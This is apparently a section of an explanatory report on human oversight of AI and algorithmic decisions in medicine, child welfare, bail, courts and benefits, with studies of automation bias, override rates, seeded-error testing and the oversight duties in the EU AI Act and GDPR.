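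The board changed one of 17 plans, adding an examination because one model had flagged an incidental scan finding that nobody had followed up. The AI helped here by catching an omission rather than by choosing a better treatment. Its treatment advice was less reliable. Board members judged one model's output potentially hazardous in 25 of 93 ratings and the other's in 14 of 83. Among other mistakes, the models overlooked earlier radiotherapy and confused taking a tissue sample with removing a tumour.

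Other boards changed more plans. Nikitaras and colleagues report that AI input refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced another 3.4% in a study of general cancer boards by Perez and colleagues. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a systematic review, describes a study by Birsin and colleagues in which a board reconsidered the stage II colon cancer cases on which it and the AI had disagreed, this time with the AI output visible. The board changed its decision in about half of these cases, or about 15% of all cases.

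These changes show that AI can influence a board, but people also follow bad advice. Independent experts could judge whether the new plans were better by comparing them with the old ones, without knowing which came after the AI output.

There is even less evidence about patients' health. Nikitaras and colleagues conclude that current research does not establish that AI improves boards' decisions or patients' outcomes in bowel cancer. Some Watson studies found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched its advice. In one group with stomach cancer, these patients lived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Frailty may explain some of this difference, because doctors often give frail patients gentler treatment than a guideline recommends, and those patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they receive.

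Measuring outcomes is feasible. In a Danish study, doctors used an AI model's estimates of the risk of death to decide how much extra care patients needed around bowel cancer surgery. Among these patients, 19.1% had severe complications, compared with 28.0% of those who had standard care. The study was not randomised, the extra care itself may explain the difference, and no tumour board used the estimates to choose a treatment.

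*Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings* is the protocol for a planned randomised trial of liver cancer boards with and without AI support. The main measure will again be concordance, but the trial will also test whether AI makes patient information more complete. To learn whether patients benefit, such a trial would also need to follow them after the meeting and compare their complications, quality of life and survival.

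## What happens in courts and public agencies?

Officials don't automatically follow the risk scores they see. In one randomised trial, showing a score to child-protection teams seems to have kept some children out of hospital. In another, showing a score to a judge made little difference to the judge's decisions. These decisions are harder to evaluate than medical ones because the decision often prevents anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise.

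The child protection and bail tools described here turn facts about a person's history into a statistical score. They are not language models.

### Decisions that change their own outcome

Suppose a score predicts that a child will probably end up in foster care, and the agency sends an investigator. If the investigator removes the child, the prediction looks right, although another investigator might have left the child at home. If the family gets help and the child stays safe, the prediction looks wrong, although the danger may have been real. If the agency never investigates, it may not find out about harm to the child. By contrast, reading a mammogram doesn't change whether the woman has cancer.

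People also disagree about what a good decision is. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also traumatize a family that has done nothing wrong. Agencies don't have enough staff to visit everyone, so visiting one family can mean not visiting another.

### A call, a score and a supervisor

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score to the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied its use up to December 2017. A worker heard the caller's concerns and could look up county records on the family, including earlier reports and criminal history. The software used such records to estimate how likely each child was to be placed outside the home and how likely someone was to report the child again. It converted these estimates to a scale of 1 to 20 and showed the worker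 the highest score for any child in the case. The worker then decided whether to send an investigator.

If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the case was labelled "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval. Supervisors therefore checked disagreement with the score only when a worker wanted to close a high-scoring case. Workers did not need approval to accept a high score or to close a case with a low one.

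The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it already investigated as many as its staff could handle. But it chose different cases. Workers investigated 71% of the cases whose correctly calculated score was high enough for the mandatory label, up from 58% before the score was introduced.

### What workers did when the score was wrong

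For part of this period, faulty database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. These errors, which would have been unethical to introduce deliberately as an experiment, let De-Arteaga and her colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They also noticed when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among the families they visited, investigators then offered services to more than half of those whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reasons for their concern.

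Workers still investigated most of the cases with a mistaken label. This doesn't prove automation bias, because the caller's allegation may have justified an investigation regardless of the score. The study also measured mistakes against the correctly calculated score, which could be a poor guide to a child's safety.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers did as well as they did because they could still see the records behind the score and had learned to judge cases before the score existed. Staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well, the same worry Bainbridge had about the second generation of plant operators.

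### Would the score alone have been fairer?

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates which children the county would have investigated if it had followed the algorithm's score alone.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
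| Workers, before the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers kept the score from widening the racial gap, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the county had a score. The gap would have been wider if workers had followed the score, perhaps partly because they would have investigated 58% of children, more than they actually did. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 11.7 points under the mandatory label, which applied to only 26% of children. Nobody knows how many children in each group needed an investigation, so the figures can't show which gap would be fair.

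The researchers' first analysis found the score alone more accurate than workers with the score (51.0% against 46.5%). After the county supplied corrected data, workers with the score had the higher figure (50.4% against 48.4%), and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

Their interviews raised a more basic problem. The outcomes workers tried to predict, and how they measured accuracy, differed from the score's. Stapleton and colleagues compare testing workers on the score's targets to rating a player at "a game they are not actually playing".

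### A score in a team meeting

Hospital records partly avoid this problem, because a child can appear in them whether or not the agency investigated. Grimon and Mills (2025) used them in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial of a similar score from the same developers. The trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022.

Teams of about five, led by at least one supervisor, met every weekday morning. They heard the full allegation read aloud, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen showed no score for a random group of families. The team discussed each case until everyone agreed, and it never had to investigate because of a score.

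Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The trial plan specified the six kinds of visit but not how to combine them, so the evidence is promising but needs to be replicated.

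The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better on grounds other than the score. When they could see the score, their notes more often mentioned the family's other children, custody, and what was new or urgent. The score was based mainly on the family's history and included nothing from the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that having a summary of the history freed the team to think about what had changed.

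The order of the meeting may also have helped, though the trial did not test this. These teams heard about the child first, whereas the online groups that predicted reoffending saw the AI's prediction before anyone spoke.

The study gave some evidence on whether the agency should make investigation compulsory above a certain score. Among children with the top score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not have the score, but only 0.1 above when it did. A compulsory rule would therefore have added little when teams had the score, although this is a comparison within a small group and not a test of such a rule.

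### Giving a judge a risk score

Soon after an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or to demand cash. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary results from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation if the case number was even.

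| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bond | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or the defendants' behavior. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but it had no substantial effect on racial differences. Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge, so others might respond differently.

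In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at slightly updated data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the score and 69.9% without it. The score evidently changed some decisions, but about as many became stricter as became more lenient.

To find out whether the changes were improvements, the researchers had to address a problem statisticians call selective labels. They could see that a signature bond was a mistake when the defendant missed a court date, but they couldn't see whether a defendant required to pay cash would have appeared without that requirement.

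Randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Let *m* be the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and missed court, and *c* the share who got one and came back. Let *r* be the unknown share who would have come back on a signature bond. The judge needlessly demanded cash from *r* − *c* of them, so the total error rate is *m* + *r* − *c*. Because chance decided who was in which group, *r* should be about the same in both, and it disappears when we subtract one error rate from the other:

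change in errors = (*m* with score − *m* without) − (*c* with score − *c* without)

This assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. In the preliminary data, *m* was 23.3% with the score and 23.1% without it, and *c* was 51.1% with the score and 51.6% without it. The judge therefore made slightly more errors with the score, but the difference was less than one percentage point and could easily be chance. For new crimes, the same calculation gives slightly fewer errors with the score. With under 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could have missed a real change of several points in either direction.

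Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime. They also tended to call for cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. A language model in the judge's place also did worse. These comparisons treat a needless demand for cash and a missed court date as equally bad. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a county considers new crimes and missed court dates very harmful, which is a value judgment that more data can't settle.

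### An assistant that cites the file

Some legal decisions have answers that a careful reader can check. A court can give a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff, when the defendant does not respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. They spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

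*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which the court had ruled for the plaintiff. In 4%, a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before the ruling.

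They then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. It divides a case into seven requirements and each requirement into smaller questions. For example, the plaintiff must state when the defendant last paid, support the date with sworn evidence and have sued within four years of it. For each question, the software:

1. finds the pages most likely to matter
2. copies out the relevant quotes and tables
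3. looks for them in the original file and discards any it can't find
4. uses the rest to write a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a link to each cited page.

Checking the quotes before writing the recommendation guards against invented evidence, though the model can still misread a genuine passage or overlook a page.

The reviewers in the experiment were 66 law students, not court staff. They had 80 minutes of training, then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Across the seven requirements, average accuracy was about 88% without it and 94% with it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Students with the assistant also spent 26% less time on each requirement, or about 13 seconds less. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so the slightly higher accuracy of students using it could be due to chance.

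The assistant helped most clearly with requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact. For example, it cut errors by 62% on whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt. Students followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from reviewers wrongly rejecting fewer valid claims, which helps plaintiffs. Defendants care more about how many bad claims reviewers catch. With the assistant, reviewers caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 without it. They caught 9 of the 11 claims that should have failed outright with the assistant and 8 without it, but 11 claims are too few to show a difference.

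The students who worked without AI were already stricter than the court. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case. A court might therefore get much of the benefit from a checklist and more time, before buying software. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court itself, which could test the assistant with experienced staff under normal time pressure.

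### Why reviewing only the flags is not enough

An assistant that reads a file can find only errors that are detectable from that file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explored what this means for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors are at least 6% of the money they give out. A state can lower its error rate by having an experienced reviewer check cases before it pays.

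The study is a simulation based on real records of past errors. No AI system examined any case. It compares three ways of choosing what to review:

| Approach | States brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Check only the discrepancies that AI flags | 19 |
| Search the cases that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain errors | 25 |
| Check the flags first, then search unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 |

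The District of Columbia counts as a state here. It was the only one that the combined approach couldn't bring below 6%.

If a caseworker mistypes the wages on a payslip, AI can compare the two numbers. If an applicant never mentions a second job, there is nothing to compare. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and that reviewers correct 80% of those it rightly flags. If visible errors account for a share *v* of the money paid wrongly, reviewing flags can remove at most about

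0.8 × 0.8 × *v* = 0.64*v*

A state with an error rate of 10% must remove 40% of its errors to get down to 6%, so *v* must be at least 63%. If *v* is lower, reviewers will run out of flags before the rate reaches 6%, however much staff time they have. In the simulation, this happens in Massachusetts, but in California flags alone bring the rate below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needs.

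Ordinary review can also find errors that weren't flagged. In the typical state, using it alone costs about seven times as much as combining it with flags. But the simulation assumes that an ordinary check has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in the part of the case it covers, whether or not they are visible. A reviewer who only rereads the same papers won't discover a second job either. She would have to question the applicant or look at outside records, so ordinary review may find fewer hidden errors than the simulation suggests.

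Under the combined approach, reviewers don't search a case for anything else once they have checked its flags, so they can miss a serious error in a case flagged for something trivial.

### Which lessons carry over from medicine

The same argument for ordinary review applies in breast screening, where radiologists who read every mammogram found cancers that the software had missed. A caller's allegation, like an older mammogram, can also give people information that the software doesn't have.

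A supervisor who sees only the cases in which a worker wants to overrule the software is a weaker safeguard than a second reader. She can stop a bad override, but she can't catch the worker wrongly agreeing with the software. An agency could also send her a random sample of the cases in which the worker agreed, or include test cases with known answers.

Medicine usually measures success by waiting to see who was right, and this method carries over least well to courts and public agencies. To test whether a score helps, an agency can do as Colorado did, showing the score for a random half of cases and choosing an outcome that its own staff don't control. It still has to weigh harm to one group against protection for another. A woman who goes for cancer screening generally shares the programme's aim of finding out whether she has cancer. But a parent or a defendant may dispute the facts, the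 rule or the aim of the decision, and may have a legal right to ask a person to review it.

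## How can a team tell whether human checking works?

A team can tell whether human checking works by counting how many of the AI's errors reviewers correct and how many new errors they introduce. Knowing how often reviewers overrule the AI isn't enough, and neither is asking them how sure they are. In one experiment, most people who missed an error were confident that there wasn't one.

### What a check needs in order to change the result

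A reviewer can correct an AI's mistake only if she can detect it, has the time and evidence to examine it, has the authority to act, and does more than retrace the AI's reasoning.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditions for effective human checking into two groups. To monitor an AI, the reviewer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs permission, skill and willingness, and there must still be something she can do. Suppose software rates a patient as safe to go home because it used old blood results. The patient will be sent home unless the screen shows the date of the results and the doctor sees it, realises that it matters and is able to stop the discharge.

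Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, show at which step such a chain fails. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to have an AI agent write short programs. Some programs contained a planted defect that the automatic tests did not reveal, and participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. The table shows what happened in the 71 attempts at these programs.

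| Step | Attempts that got this far |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the program's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total fixed to 28 of 71 (39%). Nearly all participants checked something, but many chose checks that could miss the defect. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would. Some participants asked the AI to check its own work, which can look like verification without adding independent judgement.

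These were short programming exercises, so the 39% is weak evidence about doctors or judges. But an expert can make the same mistake, for example by rechecking only the part of a scan that the software marked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI agent's outputs alone cannot reliably catch its errors. Similarly, reading only an AI summary cannot reliably reveal what it left out.

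Staff who are formally allowed to overrule software may be unable to do so in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes software that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare and tax records to recover supposed overpayments, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. A manager who wants careful checking should therefore look at what staff lose by doing it.

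Boredom is another obstacle to human checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role, information about the AI's weaknesses, and a way to concentrate on borderline cases, where they might save a student from failing unfairly.

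Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to a theory of work design in which people stay motivated when their work is stimulating, lets them build mastery, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. This is a plausible reason to give reviewers varied cases and tell them what their corrections achieved. The workshops collected preferences but did not test whether the resulting designs would help reviewers catch more errors.

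### What the override rate hides

Suppose an AI judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers override 30 of its answers, correcting 20 errors and changing 10 right answers to wrong ones.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept the answer | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| Reviewers override it | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The reviewers catch 40% of the AI's errors, and two-thirds of their overrides are right. But total errors fall only from 50 to 40, because the reviewers correct 20 errors and introduce ten new ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the same four outcomes for airport security, where a screener who stopped every bag would catch every weapon but would not distinguish dangerous bags from safe ones.

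The override rate here is 3%, which could also come from much better or much worse checking of the same AI:

| How reviewers choose the 30 answers they override | Corrections | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| They override only wrong answers | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| As in the example | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| At random | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 | About 77 |

A low override rate may mean that the AI is usually right, that reviewers aren't checking its output, or that they are afraid to disagree. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the officers should have disagreed more often.

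Whether checking helps also depends on how good the AI is. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *h* the share of its wrong answers that reviewers override, and *f* the share of its right answers that they override. Checking reduces errors if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, *e* is 5%, *h* is 40% and *f* is about 1.1%, so checking helps. Suppose a new version of the AI gets only ten cases wrong in 1,000 and the reviewers' habits stay the same. They correct four errors and introduce about ten, so total errors rise from 10 to 16. This happens because the reviewers now have fewer errors to correct and slightly more right answers that they might change to wrong ones. A team should therefore measure its checking again after a major software update.

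These totals treat a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad, so they may understate or overstate what the checking is worth.

### Planting cases with known answers

To fill in the table above, a team needs to know when the AI was wrong, which it often doesn't learn for years. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of judging whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, for example to confirm that staff have been trained and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but staff can meet every item and still catch no errors. The auditor can instead test whether staff catch errors, but this takes money and expertise and may reveal little about other settings.

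Airports have long used seeded cases to test whether security officers spot threats in baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer spots it, and gives her feedback. Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get little feedback, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. At many airports, officers whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

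A team could take old cases whose answers it knows, attach wrong AI outputs to some and right ones to others, and mix them into the normal workload. The team needs the right outputs to measure how often reviewers overrule good advice. Somebody also has to remove each planted case before it can lead to a letter, a treatment or an arrest. In Allegheny County, database faults gave child-protection workers wrong scores for real families, which amounted to an unplanned test of this kind.

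The share of planted errors that checkers catch depends heavily on which errors the team plants. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors researchers had planted in 200 radiology reports, and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%. Those were common errors, such as omissions and confusion of left and right. The best source of errors to plant is therefore the AI's own past mistakes, although these leave out mistakes nobody has discovered yet.

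Seeded cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the airport images. About a third looked wrong, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay somewhere a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it. The average hit rate at that airport was 88%, but officers may do worse on real weapons if they sometimes recognise the fakes.

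A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 8 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate is 40%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The team needs about 90 seeded errors to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. Waiting for 90 natural errors would take 1,800 cases in the example, all with verified answers. If the AI made a particular error only once in 5,000 cases, collecting 90 instances of it would take 450,000 cases.

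For some decisions, a team can't plant a wrong answer because nobody knows the right one. A court, for example, can't easily construct a bail case in which release is certainly a mistake. It could still plant factual errors, such as another person's conviction, and see whether the judge's staff notice.

### When people know they are being tested

Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants their results halfway through. Participants fixed 28% of the planted defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. One participant who had failed a task said he thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and looked harder. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

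This effect helps a team that uses seeded cases to keep people alert, but the results may overstate how well those people check on an ordinary day.

The effect may not last long either. Participants fixed a planted defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference needs confirmation, but it is a reason to spread planted cases through the year instead of holding one annual exercise. Telling staff that planted cases exist, but not when they will appear, seems fair and preserves most of the surprise.

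### Blind re-reading, times and disagreements

Blind re-reading avoids the problem of artificial cases. The team takes a random sample of finished cases and gives them to another expert, who sees neither the AI output nor the original decision. Screening services in England review interval cancers in a similar way, but a random sample can also reveal errors that nobody suspects.

In the worked example, 30 of the 970 answers that reviewers accepted are wrong, so a random sample of 100 accepted answers would contain about three errors. Rarer errors require a much larger sample. As a rule of thumb, a team that re-reads *n* random cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, the team would need to re-read about 300 cases and find no errors, assuming the re-reader never misses one.

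Re-readers make mistakes too. Suppose one is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the AI. If she re-read all 970 accepted answers, she would disagree with about 28 of the 30 wrong ones, but also with 47 of the 940 right ones. Most of her disagreements would be her own mistakes. A disagreement is therefore a reason to have a third expert look at the case, or to wait for its outcome, before calling the accepted answer wrong.

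Review times are easier to collect. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the planted defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking causes better results. Very short times are more informative, since a clerk who approves a 40-page file in ten seconds has not read it. But an experienced radiologist may need only 16 seconds for a normal mammogram, so each task needs its own lower limit.

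Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, so a manager can't use them to decide which of two colleagues is more careful.

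Disagreement rates can show a team which decisions to examine. If a hospital assigns cases at random and one doctor overrides 1% of AI answers while another overrides 8%, the difference is unlikely to come from their patients, as long as each doctor has seen enough of them. At least one of the doctors is making avoidable errors, although the rates don't show which. A team can also compare cases that experts judge before seeing the AI's answer with ordinary cases, where they see it first. If experts disagree with the AI on 15% of a random sample judged the first way but override it on only 3% of ordinary cases, its output is changing many decisions. Blind re-reading can test whether those decisions are better as a result.

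### Where to spend reviewers' time

Teams often don't have time to check every case carefully. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors.

Suppose the team in the worked example has time for either 1,000 quick checks, which catch 40% of the AI's errors in the cases checked, or 200 careful checks, which catch 80%. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 errors are among the 200 cases the AI is least sure about, and that serious cases contain no more errors than others. The table leaves out new errors that reviewers introduce.

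| What reviewers check | AI errors in those cases | Errors caught | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, quickly | 50 | 20 | Errors that take time to find |
| A random 200 | 10 | 8 | Most errors, because 800 cases get no check |
| The 200 where an error would do most harm | 10 | 8 | Errors in less serious cases |
| The 200 the AI is least sure about | 30 | 24 | All 20 errors the AI was confident about |

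Referring uncertain cases to people catches the most errors here, but only because the AI's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well. If just 10 of the 50 errors were among the uncertain cases, referral would catch no more than a random sample. Equally accurate AI systems can differ in how well their uncertainty predicts their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other needed 29.6%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss that difference in staff costs.

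The main danger of referral is that nobody checks the AI's confident errors, and staff may come to assume that somebody has cleared the cases it did not refer. Checking by risk can have the same weakness, because a team that ranks cases by where it found errors in the past will keep finding familiar errors and may overlook new ones.

A random sample catches few errors, but it is the only one of the three partial checks that shows how many remain in the unchecked cases. The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after the decision has taken effect and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. It recommends samples that cover different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the AI's confidence is low.

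Many teams would do best to check the uncertain and most serious cases carefully, and add a small random sample of the rest. A random sample of 50 of the 800 confident cases would contain only one or two errors on average, so the team would have to combine several months of samples before drawing conclusions. The team shouldn't leave the choice of cases entirely to the reviewers, because some graders in the workshops considered checking the tests that were easiest or most fun.

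### Does a second reviewer help?

A second human may add little if both people see the same AI output, because they may share its mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes the most dangerous errors as correlated ones, such as those that arise when people defer uncritically to a wrong AI answer. The two people may also leave the checking to each other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system with two official overseers.

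The worked example supports the objection. After one review, 40 errors remain: 30 that the reviewer missed and 10 that she introduced. Suppose a colleague now checks the 970 accepted answers. If she judges them independently, she catches 40% of the 30 missed errors, or 12. But if she overrides right answers as often as the first reviewer did, she also introduces about 10 new errors, leaving about 38. If the shared AI output has misled her too and she catches only 10% of the missed errors, she corrects 3 and introduces about 10, leaving about 47, which is more than the 40 that remained after the first review.

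Much of the damage comes from automatically letting the colleague's answer stand. She disagrees with the accepted answer in only 22 cases if she is independent and 13 if she isn't, so a third expert could examine each one carefully. That would remove many of the new errors, but it wouldn't catch the errors that both people missed.

A team can measure how independent two reviewers are by planting errors in some work and having each reviewer check it separately. If the second reviewer catches 40% of all the errors but only 10% of those the first missed, the two tend to miss the same errors. If the second reviewer also catches 40% of those the first missed, the second review is much more useful, because it finds four times as many of them.

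The EDPS distinguishes checks in sequence, where one person reviews another's decision, from checks in parallel, where two people decide without knowing each other's answer. Parallel checks prevent the two from influencing each other, but the AI can still influence both unless at least one of them judges the case before seeing its output. If that is impractical, the second reviewer should at least have different knowledge. A pharmacist who sees the same AI recommendation as the doctor may still notice a dangerous drug combination that another doctor would miss.

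## What do law and liability ask of the person who signs off?

European and US rules call for a person who can understand an AI output, check it and overrule it, but rarely for evidence that the person's checks work. Liability can also add pressure to accept AI advice. In experiments, people judged doctors who rejected AI advice more harshly than doctors who accepted it, at least when the advice matched standard care.

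### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone tools for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing credit or helping the police, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For mammography software, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the screening service.

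Article 14 concerns how providers build and supply the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
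- stop it safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, since training about it only partly helped the aviation crews described earlier.

The Act requires a second person in only one case. When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Even though the two people check separately, both may know whom the software picked, so a wrong match can mislead them both.

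The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged overrides would have had grounds to complain under this rule. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them.

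They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where an interval cancer can appear up to three years after the mammogram. By then, a service that had kept its logs for only the minimum period could not use them to check what the software had shown the reader.

None of this applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to an annotated online copy of *Article 26*. Most hospital tools will probably fall under the later date.

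Even then, neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A hospital could train its staff, give them authority and still never learn whether they notice wrong outputs, unless it tests them as described in the previous section.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

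A human signature does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of the argument that it does, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

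The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, would have had no duty to explain it to the woman, and the lender would have lacked the information to do so.

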